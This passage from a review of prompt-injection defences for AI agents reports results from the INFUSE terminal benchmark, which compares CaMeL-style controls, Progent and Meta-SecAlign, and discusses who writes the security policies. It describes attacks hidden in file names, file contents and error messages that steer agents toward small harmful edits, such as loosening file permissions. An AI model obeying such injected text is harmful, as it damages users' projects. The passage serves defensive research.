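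Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in October in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and 56 attacks hidden in places like file contents, file names and error messages. The researchers adapted Progent and CaMeL to this setting and compared each with no defence on the same 200 combinations of task and attack.

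| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style control | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

None of the reductions in attack success was larger than chance could explain. The only clear change was an increase in attack success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it.

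Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore injected instructions, did much better, which is the opposite of what the argument for fixed rules implies. On a larger set of 400 combinations, the smaller version reduced attack success from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent, and the larger version reduced it from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. The caveat matters most for CaMeL. Moving the whole system to a terminal was beyond the scope of their study, so they kept the idea of deriving a policy from the user's request but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The agent therefore still chose its next command after reading the attacker's text, which CaMeL prevents.

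The choice of attacks probably also made the controls look less effective. None of the 20 attacks in this comparison involved data theft. Many had the agent make a small harmful change to a project it was supposed to edit, such as lowering a version number or loosening file permissions. A rule about where data may go does little to prevent such changes, and a list of permitted commands can hardly exclude file edits when editing files is the task.

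The scoring may also have hidden some successes. A language model judged each run and counted the agent as compromised if the injection had influenced its actions or decisions, even partially. This method is reasonable for scoring a model but poorly suited to scoring an external control, because an agent that tried to run a malicious command could count as compromised even if the control blocked the command.

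Meta-SecAlign's advantage also comes from tests with attacks that were not adapted to it. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks, 96 per cent succeeded. INFUSE is good evidence that training helps against injections an agent is likely to encounter, and that adding a permission list to a terminal may achieve little. It doesn't test whether completely separating planning from reading would withstand attacks.

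### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers say it does not solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the security policies, and every policy that requires user confirmation adds to approval fatigue. Willison, who called CaMeL the first defence he had seen to claim strong guarantees, was nervous about these demands on users. After two decades in application security, he still found such policies hard to think through.

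Progent has a language model write the rules, which saves work but lets attackers try to manipulate that model. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft try to derive the rules from a profile of each agent's purpose, which they extract from company policy, the agent's role and its configuration. They point out that the same action can be right for one agent and wrong for another. An agent for security analysts should examine a malicious prompt, for example, but a travel planner has no reason to. With the profile, the score for sorting requests into legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious ones rose from 45 to 79 per cent. The check still misclassifies many requests, so it can't replace a fixed rule.

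Somebody also has to decide which sources to label as trusted, and most systems assume that whatever the user enters can be trusted. That assumption is wrong before the interpreter even starts if the user pastes a stranger's prompt into the chat, as in Check Point's attack on the code sandbox.

Commercial products already use individual rules of this type. OpenAI's check on public addresses depends on where an address came from, and Microsoft lets customers label files that Copilot may not use. Complete systems are harder to introduce because developers would have to rebuild their agents around CaMeL or adopt FIDES's planner. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES that treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This default keeps the application running, but one forgotten label can let a stranger's text pass every check. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers,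 now works at AI Sequrity, a company whose researchers helped adapt CaMeL to browsers and to teams of agents.
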